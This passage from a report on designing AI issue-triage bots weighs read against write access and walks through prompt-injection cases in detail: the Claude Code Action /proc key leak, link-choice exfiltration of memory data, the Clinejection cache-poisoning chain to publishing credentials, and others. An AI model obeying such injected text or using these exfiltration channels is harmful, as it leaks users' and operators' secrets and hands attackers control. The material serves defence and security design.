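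Agents need to read little of a repository. *RepoMirage* (2026) reports that on the SWE-bench Verified issues GPT-5 resolved, it opened 2.15 files on average and no more than three in 88% of cases. The repositories in that set average about 760 Python files, so GPT-5 opened roughly 0.3% of the files. Memorization may have helped it find the right ones. Even so, an operator couldn't put those two or three files in the prompt instead, because choosing them is most of the task.

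### Incidents and security alerts

When a cloud service fails, the first report usually describes symptoms. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) collected 950 public incident reports from five cloud systems, removed sentences that gave away the cause, and asked eight models to infer the cause from the title and a summary. In one incident, Gmail delivered messages late around the world because engineers had changed a setting that affected how it managed traffic, but the symptoms alone could fit many other causes.

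The researchers call the scores modest. They measure how closely an answer resembles the engineers' explanation, so a well-phrased wrong answer can score well. Adding five similar past incidents to the prompt brought the answers slightly closer in meaning to the engineers' explanations. The researchers did not test what logs would add. *TrioXpert* (2025) provides some evidence from a system that diagnoses faults using logs, traces (records of a request's path through the software) and numerical measurements. Performance fell on both datasets when its developers removed the logs and traces, and also when they removed the measurements.

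Sending an incident to the right team is easier, especially if the item names the service that failed. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), 90.7% of incidents detected by automatic monitors reached the right team on the first attempt. The study attributes this partly to the monitors putting the service's name in the incident's title. It didn't test language models, but it suggests that the software that creates an item can add the context, as an alternative to giving a model read access.

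In the experiment by Siavash and colleagues, GPT-5.5 picked the right developer for 97% of 37 issues using past assignments and handwritten rules about who handles which part of the code. One rule assigned a particular kind of build error in one package to one person. Rules that specific may not work as well on new issues.

The clearest comparison of triage with and without lookups is *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026), which tested four small models. Each model received an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour" and a summary of network events from the surrounding half hour, listing totals, the most common warnings and the busiest addresses. In one condition, the model judged the alert from that material alone. In the other, it first chose database queries and a keyword search to run on the logs. Ordinary code ran them, and further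 calls to the same model summarised the results and gave a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain. Each model judged one real attack and one harmless period 100 times in each condition.

| Model | Attack called malicious, without queries | Attack called malicious, with queries | Harmless period called benign, without queries | Harmless period called benign, with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
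| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 94% | 14% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 81% | 100% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% | 95% | 63% | 85% |

Without queries, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5-mini nearly always answered "uncertain" about the attack. That answer is safe but leaves all the work to the analyst. Gemma called the attack benign every time and Qwen did so in 35% of runs, so a tool that acted on their verdicts would have hidden the attack in those runs. Gemma's perfect score on the harmless period means little, since without queries it called everything benign.

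These differences are very large, but they come from only two cases. Repeating a case 100 times shows how consistent a model is but not how well it would handle other attacks. The researchers also invented the alert and deliberately made it uninformative, whereas many real alerts name a known attack. The condition with queries included an extra summarising step, which may have contributed to the improvement.

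Query access alone doesn't make a model a good investigator. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) let models query 57 tables of security logs to answer questions about attacks, and the best model earned a reward of 0.606. The benchmark's developers considered it far from solved. Anand (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, found that the performance of five leading models varied with the format of the data and the wording of the prompt.

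### Why seeing the results matters

An investigator usually decides what to look up next after seeing the last result. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss what happens without this feedback loop, using the example of an agent that answers questions from a database. Normally the agent writes an SQL query, reads the result, and revises the query until it can answer the question. But if outsiders can write to the database, the results may contain prompt injections.

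In a safer version, the model writes the query and the code to analyse the results but never sees the results, so prompt injections in the database can't reach it. The model can still produce a single query and a chart, but it can't judge whether the data answers the question.

Suppose someone asks which of two products has the better sales outlook, and the model searches by product name in a table that uses product codes, so the query returns nothing. If the model received that empty result, it could search again using the codes. Ordinary software could catch this failure by checking for empty results, but it would have more trouble detecting plausible figures from the wrong year.

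The model also can't use the result of one lookup to choose the next. Suppose an error message names one file, each file refers to ten others, and the fault is three references away. An agent that follows the right reference each time reads four files. Code that fetches every file the model might need would have to fetch 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111. Real agents take wrong turns, and many references lead to the same files, so the difference would usually be smaller, but it grows quickly with each further reference.

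The test of coding agents described in The Decoder fits this argument. A single keyword search barely beat chance, partly because words from a bug description such as "RuntimeWarning on Overflow" appear more often in a project's templates and documentation than in its source code. Agents that searched step by step did much better, but they also differed from keyword search in other ways, so the feedback loop may not explain the whole gap.

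Developers of incident tools have tried both approaches. Microsoft's RCACopilot, an early example, followed predefined procedures for handling incidents, then used a language model to predict the category of the cause. A later system, RCAgent, used tools in sequence to gather and analyse data. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which surveys both systems, argues that the quality of a diagnosis depends on the system's language skills, the order in which it uses its tools, and when it stops.

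Some jobs lose little without a feedback loop. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant can normally plan its actions before reading any messages, though they argue for usefulness rather than measure it. The alert experiment also complicates the case for the loop. Its models could request a second round of queries, but GPT-5-mini and Qwen never did so for the attack and still recognised it in 100% and 95% of runs. Most of their queries came from a fixed menu. A script that ran the whole menu for every alert and put the results in the prompt might have worked just as well, although Eilertsen and colleagues didn't test one. The attack was also easy to spot, with 286 failed logins to a single account, and a quieter intrusion would probably need follow-up queries.

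### When more context hurts

Extra material can make a model's answers worse. When Siavash and colleagues repeated their priority test with up to five similar bugs from the project's old bug tracker added to each prompt, all ten models became less accurate. GPT-5.4 mini fell from 67% to 54%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 64% to 56%. When the researchers added old pairs of duplicates to the duplicate test, accuracy fell for seven models, rose for two and stayed the same for one. GPT-4o's accuracy fell the most because it wrongly flagged many more issues as duplicates.

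The models already had examples from the current tracker, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have done better with no context. The old examples may have reflected different habits, and the researchers suggest that the old duplicate pairs didn't transfer well. Operators can test each source separately to see which ones help.

Reading also takes time and money. *TrioXpert* couldn't be tested without its log filter, because the unfiltered logs exceeded the models' input limits. In the alert experiment, GPT-5-mini requested a second round of queries in 98% of its runs on the harmless period and still ended up uncertain every time.

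### Which jobs tolerate isolation

The jobs below are ordered by how much the model needs to look things up itself, from least to most. The order is a judgement, because no controlled comparison exists for several of the jobs.

| Job | What the model can do from the item alone | Can ordinary code supply the rest in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for missing details | Most of the job | Yes: the project's checklist |
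| Choose a simple label | Most of the job | Yes: the permitted labels and their definitions |
| Send the item to a team | Often enough, if the item names the service or component | Yes: a list of who owns what |
| Set a priority | A rough estimate | Partly: definitions and recent decisions, but not how many users a fault affects |
| Find duplicates | Almost nothing | Mostly: a shortlist from a search, which may miss the match |
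| Judge a security alert | Little if the alert is vague, more if it is detailed | Partly: results from a fixed set of log queries |
| Find the cause of a fault or incident | A guess, helped by memory if the code is well known | Rarely: the next place to look depends on what the last one showed |

An isolated model can do the first three jobs well, and it can set priorities if a rough estimate is good enough. It can find duplicates only if other software does the searching. Alerts are a borderline case, because a fixed set of queries may be enough for obvious attacks but not for subtle ones. Tracing a fault through unfamiliar code is the job least suited to an isolated model. An operator who wants one bot to do all of these jobs can give its parts different access, for example by isolating the part that chooses labels but not the part that searches the code.

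## What read access grants, and when a read sends information out

An operator who gives each part of a bot different access needs to know exactly what each kind allows. Read access is permission to fetch data beyond the item being triaged, but not to change that data. Two bots with read access can differ greatly in how much data they can reach and in whether fetching it reveals anything to others.

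### From the issue to the machine

In the running example, the narrowest scope is the new issue. The next is the repository, with its source code, history and other issues. If the repository is public, the bot can't leak its contents, but strangers wrote much of them. After that comes the organisation, including its private repositories and perhaps its customer records. The bot may also be able to read the machine its tools run on, including all its files, settings and running programs.

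The bot's credential determines how much of the repository and the organisation it can read. The operating system controls access to the machine, and an operator can grant that access without meaning to. A tool that opens files can open any file the account running it can, unless something else limits it.

Read access to the machine a bot runs on can also expose systems outside it. According to Microsoft, a runner, the temporary virtual machine that carries out a GitHub Actions job, may contain repository contents, GitHub's own credential, cloud credentials, and keys for publishing software or using outside services. A bot that can read such a key can disclose it, and an attacker who obtains the key can use everything it gives access to without further help from the bot.

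### The file-reading flaw in Claude Code Action

In 2026, Microsoft found a case of this in Anthropic's Claude Code Action, which runs the Claude Code assistant inside a GitHub Actions job, where it can respond to issues and pull requests. Anthropic had planned for hostile text. If people without permission to change the repository could trigger the job, the action removed secrets from the environment variables of shell commands. Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts, often including keys. The action also supported a Linux sandbox for these commands.

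The file-reading tool, Read, ran outside the sandbox as part of the assistant's own process. That process still had its original environment variables, including the key it used to call Anthropic's models. Linux presents a process's environment variables as a file, so Read could open that file and return the key.

Microsoft's researchers confirmed this in a lab workflow that outsiders could trigger and that had environment variable cleaning switched on. Their injected text got the model to open the file and alter the key before repeating it. The model would probably have refused to repeat an obvious key, but because this one was altered, it didn't refuse. GitHub's scanner, which blanks out text that matches known types of credential, also didn't recognise the altered key.

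Read sends nothing out, so an attacker would have needed another way to collect the key. Depending on the workflow's settings, the bot could have put it in a web request, a shell command, a comment or the job's log. An attacker could find out which of these were available, because a public repository's workflow settings are public too.

Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in version 2.1.128 of Claude Code. Read now refuses to open several files in `/proc`, the directory where Linux presents information about running processes. As Microsoft describes the fix, Read still runs outside the sandbox. Blocking these files closes the reported path, but a blocklist doesn't protect secrets in files it omits.

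Testing from outside may not reveal a flaw like this. The researchers first had a leading AI model probe the system for an hour without the source code, and it found nothing useful. They found the flaw after giving a model the code and directing its analysis.

According to the programmer Simon Willison, the security company PromptArmor showed in November 2025 that the file-viewing tools in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, blocked access to a credentials file because it was on the project's list of ignored files, but the model then read it with a shell command. A bot can therefore read any file that at least one of its tools can open, so restricting one tool achieves little if another can open the same file. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the relevant principle complete mediation: every request from the untrusted part of a system must pass a check against the security policy.

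### Why a "safe" request can carry data

A bot can open a file on its own disk without anyone else learning about it, but fetching a web page sends a request to another computer, and the model may have chosen what that request contains.

HTTP, the protocol for web requests, classes GET, the method browsers use to fetch a page, as "safe", a technical term that can hide this difference. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* defines a safe method as one that doesn't alter the state of the server, and calls the operation read-only. This classification lets a browser fetch pages in advance on the assumption that doing so won't place an order or delete a record.

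"Safe" in this sense means safe for the server, and a safe request can still reveal the sender's secrets. Every GET request includes an address, and whoever composes the address can put data in it. As OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains, websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request. If an attacker gets a model to request an address that contains private data, the attacker can read the data in the log. The user may never notice, because an application can make the request in the background while it previews a link or loads an image.

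A web address can carry a lot of data. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) notes that the HTTP standard recommends support for addresses of at least 8,000 bytes. If each character is one of 64 possibilities, it carries 6 bits, so 8,000 characters can carry 48,000 bits, enough for 375 keys of 128 bits each. This is more than three times the capacity of the 2,000-character comment discussed earlier.

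Reschke and colleagues define a new HTTP method called QUERY. Like GET, it is safe in the sense that the client requests no change, but a QUERY request also carries a body. Putting a user's search terms in the body can keep them out of logs, since servers are more likely to log addresses than content. But if a firewall allowed a bot to use any safe method, the bot could send a whole document to an attacker's server.

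Strictly speaking, a logged request is a mutation, because the log entry is a lasting change outside the model. HTTP's definition of a read-only request ignores the entry because the client didn't ask for it. But the entry can contain data the model sent, so an operator trying to prevent exfiltration has to take it into account. "Read-only" is therefore an incomplete description of any tool that contacts other computers.

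### Leaking data by choosing links

Operators can restrict which addresses a bot may request, most simply with a list of trusted sites. OpenAI considers such lists helpful but insufficient. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request to a trusted site can end up at an attacker's. Strict lists also produce frequent warnings, which people learn to click through.

Attackers can also use some trusted sites themselves. Willison describes two cases. Antigravity's default list included a service where anyone can create an address and inspect the requests it receives. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, could contact Anthropic's servers, and PromptArmor got it to upload a user's files there with an attacker's key, which let the attacker retrieve them.

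Anthropic chose a stricter rule for its web-fetch tool, which it released to developers in September 2025. The model could fetch only exact addresses that the user had entered or that the companion search tool had returned. If an injection told the model to add private data to an attacker's address and visit it, ordinary code would block the request. Anthropic also warned developers about using the tool where the model handles both untrusted input and sensitive data (Willison, 2025).

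However, the tool could follow links on pages it had already fetched. Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul exploited this in Claude's chat service, which remembers details from a user's earlier conversations. Paul built a site whose pages had links for the letters of the alphabet, and each link led to another page of links. Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by following the links one at a time. The site showed these pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the attack harder to spot.

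The attacker had written every address in advance, so only Claude's choice of links revealed private information. According to dyb's *The Read-Only Lie*, Paul published the attack on 9 July 2026, and each page had 27 links. Each choice therefore carried log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits, and about 30 choices carried roughly 143 bits, slightly more than a 128-bit key. The same calculation applies to a bot that chooses among permitted labels. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetches.

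The remaining rule relies on a trustworthy user, which a triage tool may not have. If the application puts a stranger's issue into the user's message, the fetch tool may treat addresses in the issue as ones the user entered. An attacker could then write an issue that includes a link for each letter. This is an inference from the rule, not a reported attack, but it is a reason to check how a fetch tool decides whose addresses to accept.

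OpenAI instead lets its agents fetch an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found it on the public web. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site or the user has to approve the request. A triage bot that starts whenever a stranger opens an issue has no user to approve the request, so it would have to do without the page.

An address that the crawler found independently is unlikely to contain a user's secrets, but the model's choice among such addresses can still reveal those secrets. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes how an attacker could use 36 pages that the crawler has already found, one for each letter and digit. OpenAI acknowledges this weakness in its paper. With thousands of pages, the attacker could send more information per request.

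Embrace The Red suggests keeping a temporary copy of each page, or forbidding repeat visits within a session, so that the attacker's server sees each address only once. This would stop a bot from spelling a word with a repeated letter, but a bot that visits each of 36 pages once could still send up to log₂(36!) ≈ 138 bits through the order of its visits, since there are 36! possible orders. If the requests arrive out of order, the attacker learns only which pages the bot visited, and the limit falls to 36 bits.

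### Searches and name lookups

A web search sends the query to whoever runs the search service, and sometimes to others. Willison reports an attack that Abi Raghuram demonstrated in September 2025 on the agent in Notion, an application for shared documents. Hidden text in a PDF caused the agent to read a private client list and put the clients' names and revenue into a web search. The search tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms, so the data could reach a server the attacker chose. Willison suggested removing support for addresses. That would normally keep private data in a query from reaching the attacker, but the search company would still receive it.

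OpenAI also treats a search as a possible leak. It has a check meant to detect when an agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. In Deep Research, OpenAI's research agent, the check covers searches as well as page visits.

Data can leave through a name lookup even when the machine never loads a page, as in the `ping` case described earlier. A firewall that blocks web traffic but allows lookups of any name leaves this channel open. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies the case as a violation of least privilege, which means giving a component only the permissions its task requires. The assistant may not have needed permission to run every shell command with any arguments.

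### Five tools for the running example

Suppose the operator of the issue bot is considering five tools, all described as read-only. The first reads files from a copy of the public repository on the bot's own machine.

| Tool | Private data the model could see | Who could have written the text it returns | What it sends, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a checked-out file | None in the public code; the machine's keys if the tool accepts any path | Anyone whose changes the project accepted | Nothing |
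| Search public issues | None | Anyone with an account | Search terms, to GitHub |
| Query a customer database | Customers' records, as far as the credential allows | Customers, and anyone who can fill in a form that feeds the database | A query, to the operator's own database |
| Fetch a URL | None, if the page is public | Whoever controls the page | The address, to a server that an attacker may run |
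| List private repositories | The names of private projects | Usually only staff | A request with a broad credential, to GitHub |

Four of the five tools may send a request over a network, but only fetching a URL can send information straight to an attacker. A search of public issues goes to GitHub, which already stores the organisation's repositories. A stranger who opens an issue can't read GitHub's logs, so the search gives an attacker nothing.

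The database gives access to the most private data, and strangers may have written some of its text. Willison describes a case from September 2025 in which researchers submitted a prompt injection through a Salesforce web form for potential customers. When an employee later asked Salesforce's agent about that entry, the agent collected other potential customers' email addresses, which leaked through an image URL.

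A list of private repositories can reveal an unannounced product or a client through the project names alone. The credential used to list the repositories may also give access to their contents, depending on how the operator set it up.

Two tools that are harmless on their own can leak private data when a bot has both. A bot that can list private repositories and fetch public pages can put the repository names in a URL, and fetching that URL sends the names to an outside server. Removing the fetch tool isn't enough if the bot can also write free-text comments, since the GitLost leak went out in an ordinary public reply.

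The bot needs only two of these tools for its five jobs. It uses the issue search to find duplicates and the checked-out files to point to the relevant code. The operator can leave out the other three and lose little, except when private code causes a public bug.

### Granting one file

Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, has a triage bot that uses Claude Code Action to help assign each new issue in one of its main public repositories to a team. On 27 February 2026, an account that claimed to be an autonomous AI agent opened two issues containing injections meant to make the bot relabel every open issue and edit the file that lists who is responsible for which code. The model recognised both attempts and ignored them, according to Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper in *When an AI agent came knocking*. They also found that even an attacker who ran code in that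 workflow could not have obtained any sensitive secrets or changed the repository's code.

More than 10,000 public workflows were using Claude Code Action when Hamsen and colleagues wrote their account in March 2026. They advise operators to limit the model to specific tools and to name the files each tool may use. For example, a workflow can permit `Read(./pr.json)`, which covers one file, instead of `Read`. Their sample workflow labels pull requests by title:

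1. Ordinary code writes the title and number of the pull request to `pr.json`.
2. The model reads that file and writes one of three categories to `category.txt`, the only file it may edit.
3. Ordinary code checks that the answer is one of the three categories and stops the job if it isn't.
4. A separate step applies the label. The workflow passes the GitHub credential only to this step.

If the software enforces the file restriction as Hamsen and colleagues describe, the model can't read the rest of the repository or the machine's environment variables. The restriction would then have blocked the attack Microsoft found, without anyone having to list the dangerous files. But the action can't run without the key for Anthropic's models, so the sample workflow supplies that key in the same step as the model. An operator who relies on the restriction should therefore test it, for instance by checking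 that the software refuses a request for a different file.

Hamsen and colleagues also recommend putting untrusted text in a file rather than directly in the prompt. The text still enters the model's context when the model reads the file, so an injection can still work.

Ordinary code can mishandle untrusted text too. About two hours before it opened the issues, the same account had attacked another Datadog repository by putting a command in a file name. The workflow there copied the name into a shell script, which ran the command. The attacker added a branch with a harmless commit, but Datadog's repository rules protected the main code. The sample workflow avoids this by passing the title to the script as a value that the shell doesn't execute.

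A single file is enough for choosing a label, but not for finding the relevant code. For that, the operator can grant read access to the whole checked-out folder and nothing else on the machine. Ordinary code downloads the repository before the model starts, so the model's file tools don't need the network. The operator could also download the public issues on a schedule and let the model search the local copy for duplicates. The search would then send no information out, but it would miss duplicates posted after the last download.

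## The argument for restricting changes rather than reading

A bot that works from a local copy of the public code and issues can do most of its job without changing anything. Many designers turn this into a general rule: let the model read widely, and put the strict limits on what it can change. The case for the rule has four premises:

1. Triage needs a lot of reading and very little writing.
2. The worst damage comes through mutation.
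3. The changes a triage tool has to make are few, so an operator can list them and check each one.
4. A read on its own changes nothing.

If all four are true, limits on reading make the tool much less useful and prevent little harm, while limits on writing prevent a lot of harm and barely reduce its usefulness.

### Who recommends this balance

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends using "deterministic safeguards to constrain an LLM's actions" instead of only trying to keep malicious content away from the model, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. A deterministic safeguard is ordinary code that applies the same rule every time, such as a check that a label is on the permitted list. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) gives a similar principle for the company's agent system, "stage and vet all writes".

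Both organisations treat reading as a risk. GitHub's engineers assume that an agent will also try to read things it shouldn't and communicate over unintended channels. According to Computer Weekly, the NCSC advises giving a model no more privileges than the people it interacts with. The issue bot interacts with strangers who can't read the private repositories, so it shouldn't read them either. Taken literally, the advice would also stop the bot from labelling issues, because an ordinary GitHub user can comment on a public project's issues but can't label them. An operator can follow the advice for reading but has to make an exception for the writes that triage requires.

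Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state the most general version of the argument. They write that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions", meaning actions with negative side effects on the system or its environment. This principle covers confidentiality as well as changes. At a minimum, the agent must not be able to call tools that can break the system's integrity or confidentiality. Its output also mustn't create downstream risks, for example by carrying private data out in a link or by manipulating how an agent behaves later. A bot that can read a private repository and reply in public violates the principle even if it can't change any files.

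*How GitHub's agentic security principles make our AI agents as secure as possible* (Zhade, 2025) also lists leaks first among the risks of GitHub's own hosted agents. Its example of a severe leak is an agent that sends a malicious server a credential with write access. That leak matters mainly because it lets an attacker make changes.

### The Cline incident

The strongest support for restricting changes is what happened to Cline, an open-source coding assistant with about 5 million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow that used Claude Code Action to analyse and answer every new issue. Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) reports that anyone with a GitHub account could start the bot by opening an issue, and that the model had eight tools: three for finding and reading files, two for changing files, two for using the web, and Bash, which runs any shell command.

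Anthropic had warned against opening the action to everyone. A November 2025 copy of its *Security* page calls the setting a significant security risk and says to use it only for workflows with "extremely limited permissions", such as ones that label issues.

According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident, the workflow's GitHub credential could read the repository and write to issues, but it couldn't change the code. The only secret directly exposed was the key for Anthropic's models. An operator who checked only these permissions might have expected an attacker to do no worse than vandalise some issues and steal the key.

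Khan, a security researcher, found a path from an issue's title to the credentials that Cline used to publish its software:

1. The workflow copied the title into the model's prompt. An injection there could get the model to install a software package with Bash.
2. The package came with a script that ran automatically during installation. The attacker's code therefore ran on the machine without the model ever seeing it.
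3. That code could replace files in the repository's build cache, a store of files that jobs keep so that later jobs don't have to download or build them again.
4. Every night at about 2 a.m. UTC, a release job loaded files from the same cache. The attacker's code would then run inside the release job and could steal its publishing credentials.

The third step had to work around a restriction on GitHub Actions caches. Every job that runs on a repository's main branch can read from and write to that branch's cache, even if nobody has set the job up to use it. But a job can't overwrite an existing entry, and the triage job had no permission to delete one. GitHub automatically removes the entries that have gone unused the longest once a cache exceeds 10 GB, so the attacker could add more than 10 GB of junk to make GitHub remove the legitimate entries, then save malicious ones under the same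 names. GitHub did this clearing only once a day until 20 November 2025, when it began clearing a cache as soon as it passed the limit. That change let an attacker finish the replacement in a few minutes from one job.

Willison's *6th March 2026* post stresses that the triage and release jobs used the same name for their cached files. Khan's and Rizwan's accounts suggest that the attack didn't depend on the shared name. The attacker's code could use any name, so sharing a cache was enough.

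The nightly job published test versions, but its three credentials also worked for the main releases. Two were for stores that distribute code editor extensions and issue credentials per publisher, not per extension. The third was for npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, where Cline used one package for both kinds of release. Cline told Khan that its production releases required a maintainer's approval. That protected the official release process, but anyone with the npm credential could publish directly.

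Khan reproduced the beginning of the attack on a copy of the repository, where the model, Claude Opus 4.5, installed the planted package in every attempt. He reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026, followed up three times without getting a substantive answer, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and started replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm credential and left the exposed one active.

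On 17 February, someone used that credential to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The release installed a second program, OpenClaw, without asking the user. OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source agent, but it can run commands and read files on the user's machine. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before Cline withdrew the release. Cline's program was identical to the previous version, and Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data.

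The attack could have been far worse. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) points out that an attacker with the credentials for the extension stores could have sent malicious code to every developer whose editor updates Cline automatically.

### Who did it

The bot's configuration and the unauthorised release are well documented. The official advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) reproduces, confirms that an unauthorised party used a compromised npm credential to publish the release. How that party got the credential is less certain. Rizwan explains what an attacker *could* do through the triage bot and the cache, but says only that "a third party" published the release.

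Khan found circumstantial evidence that somebody had used the cache. Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly jobs failed in an unusual way that matches the traces of Cacheract, a tool Khan had written to demonstrate cache attacks. He calls the triage bot "the most obvious path" for this attack but doesn't claim to have proved it.

In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) used an AI investigation tool to recover a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. Someone had opened the issue in Cline's repository on 28 January, 12 days before Khan went public, and its title contained an injection much like the ones Khan had tested. Khan had run his tests in a public repository, so the attacker had probably copied his injections from there.

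Bargury says with high confidence that whoever opened this issue stole the credentials and later published the release. He doesn't know who controlled the account, which no longer exists. He thinks it belonged to someone hunting for bugs, partly because the release did no obvious damage and because the same account had tested a repository that another company had set up for that purpose. His theory of the theft fits the dates. However, the issue pointed to a package that would have downloaded and run a script, and Bargury couldn't recover that script, so nobody can check whether it attacked the cache.

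Snyk wrote in its summary that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure, which is misleading about the order of events. Cline had deleted the triage workflow by then, so if the credential leaked through the bot, it must have leaked earlier. An anonymous person also emailed Khan on 10 February, claiming to have working Cline credentials.

### What Khan's fix would have prevented

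Khan advised Cline to take Bash and the two file-changing tools away from the triage bot, leaving it able only to read files and run the GitHub commands it needed. He also recommended that jobs with publishing credentials stop loading cached files, and that nightly releases have their own publishing identity. Either of the first two measures would have prevented an attacker from using an issue title to reach the credentials. The third would have let the thief publish only nightly releases.

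Snyk agrees that triage bots don't need Bash or tools that change files. Cline removed its bot, and Rizwan promises that any future automation will be "scoped to read-only operations with no shell access". He compares the old setup to giving every GitHub user a shell.

This is a good trade because the bot could still have read the code, found related issues and answered the reporter, but a stranger could no longer have run commands on the machine. Some risk would have remained. Microsoft later found a flaw in Claude Code Action's file-reading tool that was probably already there in February. If so, an injection could have made the restricted bot read Cline's key for Anthropic's models and post it in a comment, though Cline's releases would have been safe.

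### Changes that a read-only credential doesn't prevent

A credential limits only the requests that a service checks against it. Cline's triage job couldn't edit code in the repository, but files it left in the cache could end up running inside the job that published Cline's software. The phrase "read-only access to the repository" accurately described the credential but didn't cover everything the job could change.

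GitHub's cache rules also had a gap. Deleting an entry required a special permission and creating one didn't, but the cache had a size limit, so creating enough entries had the same effect as deleting the old ones. Operators can't find a gap like this by reading a list of permissions, because it comes from how two rules interact.

A more reliable method is to ask what will still exist after the job ends, and who or what will read it next. Lampson's storage channels work the same way: one program leaves data where another will find it. For a triage bot, the likely places are these:

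| State | How the bot could change it | What might read it later |
|---|---|---|
| Build cache | By running code in a job that shares the cache | Other jobs, including releases |
| The bot's memory | By saving notes about an issue | The same bot, when it handles other people's issues |
| Job logs | By printing text or the results of its tools | Maintainers, and any AI tool that investigates failed jobs |
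| The machine's disk | By creating or altering files | The next job, if the operator reuses the machine |

Memory is the easiest of these to overlook because it looks like part of the model rather than something the model changes. Suppose the bot saves a short summary of each issue to help it find duplicates. On Monday, a stranger could write an issue that gets the bot to save a false note, and that note could cause the bot to close somebody else's report on Friday. Nothing in the Friday report itself would look wrong. This is one way output can manipulate an agent's later behaviour, a risk that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' principle explicitly includes.

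Logs can carry text from one tool to another. If the issue bot prints a hostile title in its log, a second tool that summarises failed jobs for the maintainers reads it too, perhaps with credentials that allow it to do more. The second tool's operator may not realise that outsiders can write to its input.

Temporary machines solve only part of the problem. Cline's triage job ran on a machine that GitHub discarded afterwards, but the cache survived because GitHub stores it elsewhere. The hard part is knowing that such state exists. Most of the other fixes are simple, such as starting each issue with an empty memory, treating logs as untrusted text, and building releases from freshly downloaded files.

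### How well the premises hold

The claim that triage needs little writing is true of all five jobs in the running example, but less true of bots that try to reproduce a bug, as Astro's agents do. These bots normally have to install the project, run code and create files. The claim holds for these bots too if "writing" means only changes that outlast the job. An agent can be allowed to change anything on a machine that has no useful credentials, shares no cache with other jobs, and is deleted afterwards.

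The other half of that premise is that triage needs a lot of reading, but the five jobs need little beyond the public code and issues. The premise therefore supports letting a triage tool read freely within a chosen area, but not letting it read everything.

Whether the worst damage comes from changes depends on what the operator needs to protect. Publishing software under Cline's name was more dangerous than reading Cline's code, which was already public. But the attack Khan described also relied on disclosure. A change to the cache exposed a credential, which allowed someone to publish a release. Preventing the exposure would have stopped the attack just as well as preventing the change.

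A change is also often easier to notice and undo than a leak. Likhith's company, StepSecurity, which monitors npm, flagged the Cline release 14 minutes after it appeared, partly because it came from an ordinary user account, while earlier releases had come from an automated process. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. A leak, by contrast, may leave no sign, and nobody can take back what an attacker has read. An operator can replace a leaked key but not a customer's medical details. The premise is therefore plausible for a public software project but doubtful for a company whose support tickets are full of personal data.

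An operator can't list and check every change a bot could make if the bot has a shell, because that one tool can make any change the machine can. Even a short list of commands can allow more than it seems to. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss an assistant that may use only one command for finding files and one for moving them. An injection could make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

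Even when the model has no shell, the check has to cover every part of the change. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examines a workflow published by Google in which the model Gemini labels a batch of issues on a schedule. Ordinary code checked that each label was permitted, but not that the issue number belonged to the batch. An injection in one issue could therefore change the labels on an unrelated issue or pull request. In a repository with eight labels and 10,000 issues, leaving the issue number unchecked raises the number of ways to apply one label from 8 to 80,000. Google has since changed the workflow.

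Checking that the issue number belongs to the batch still leaves a smaller problem. If the model reads the whole batch together, a hostile issue can influence the labels of the others. Running the model separately on each issue, with ordinary code supplying the issue number, would prevent that but require more calls to the model.

The same study found a more serious mistake in one of GitHub's starter workflows, which are templates that projects can copy. The model only had to summarise a new issue, but the workflow passed the model's output to a script in a way that could let an attacker run commands. The code that carries out a permitted change therefore has to treat the model's output as untrusted, just like the stranger's original text.

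Comments are the hardest case because an operator can't list the permitted ones, as they can with labels. Code can limit a comment's length and remove links, but it can't reliably tell whether the comment is true or contains a disguised secret. In Microsoft's test, an altered key got past GitHub's secret scanner. The premise is strong for labels and priorities but weak for free text, even though posting a comment is only one item on the list.

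Reading can have side effects. As described earlier, fetching a page can send data to whoever runs the server. Some reading tools can also do more than read. The `find` command, which searches for files, can run a program on every file it finds, so Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend replacing it with a tool that can only search. Reading from a cache like GitHub's can also change it, because using an entry makes it less likely to be removed next.

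These exceptions are manageable. The more important problem is that reading changes how the model behaves afterwards. Reading a hostile issue alters no files, but every request the model then makes may serve the attacker. The safety of a read therefore depends on what the model can do next.

### Integrity and secrecy

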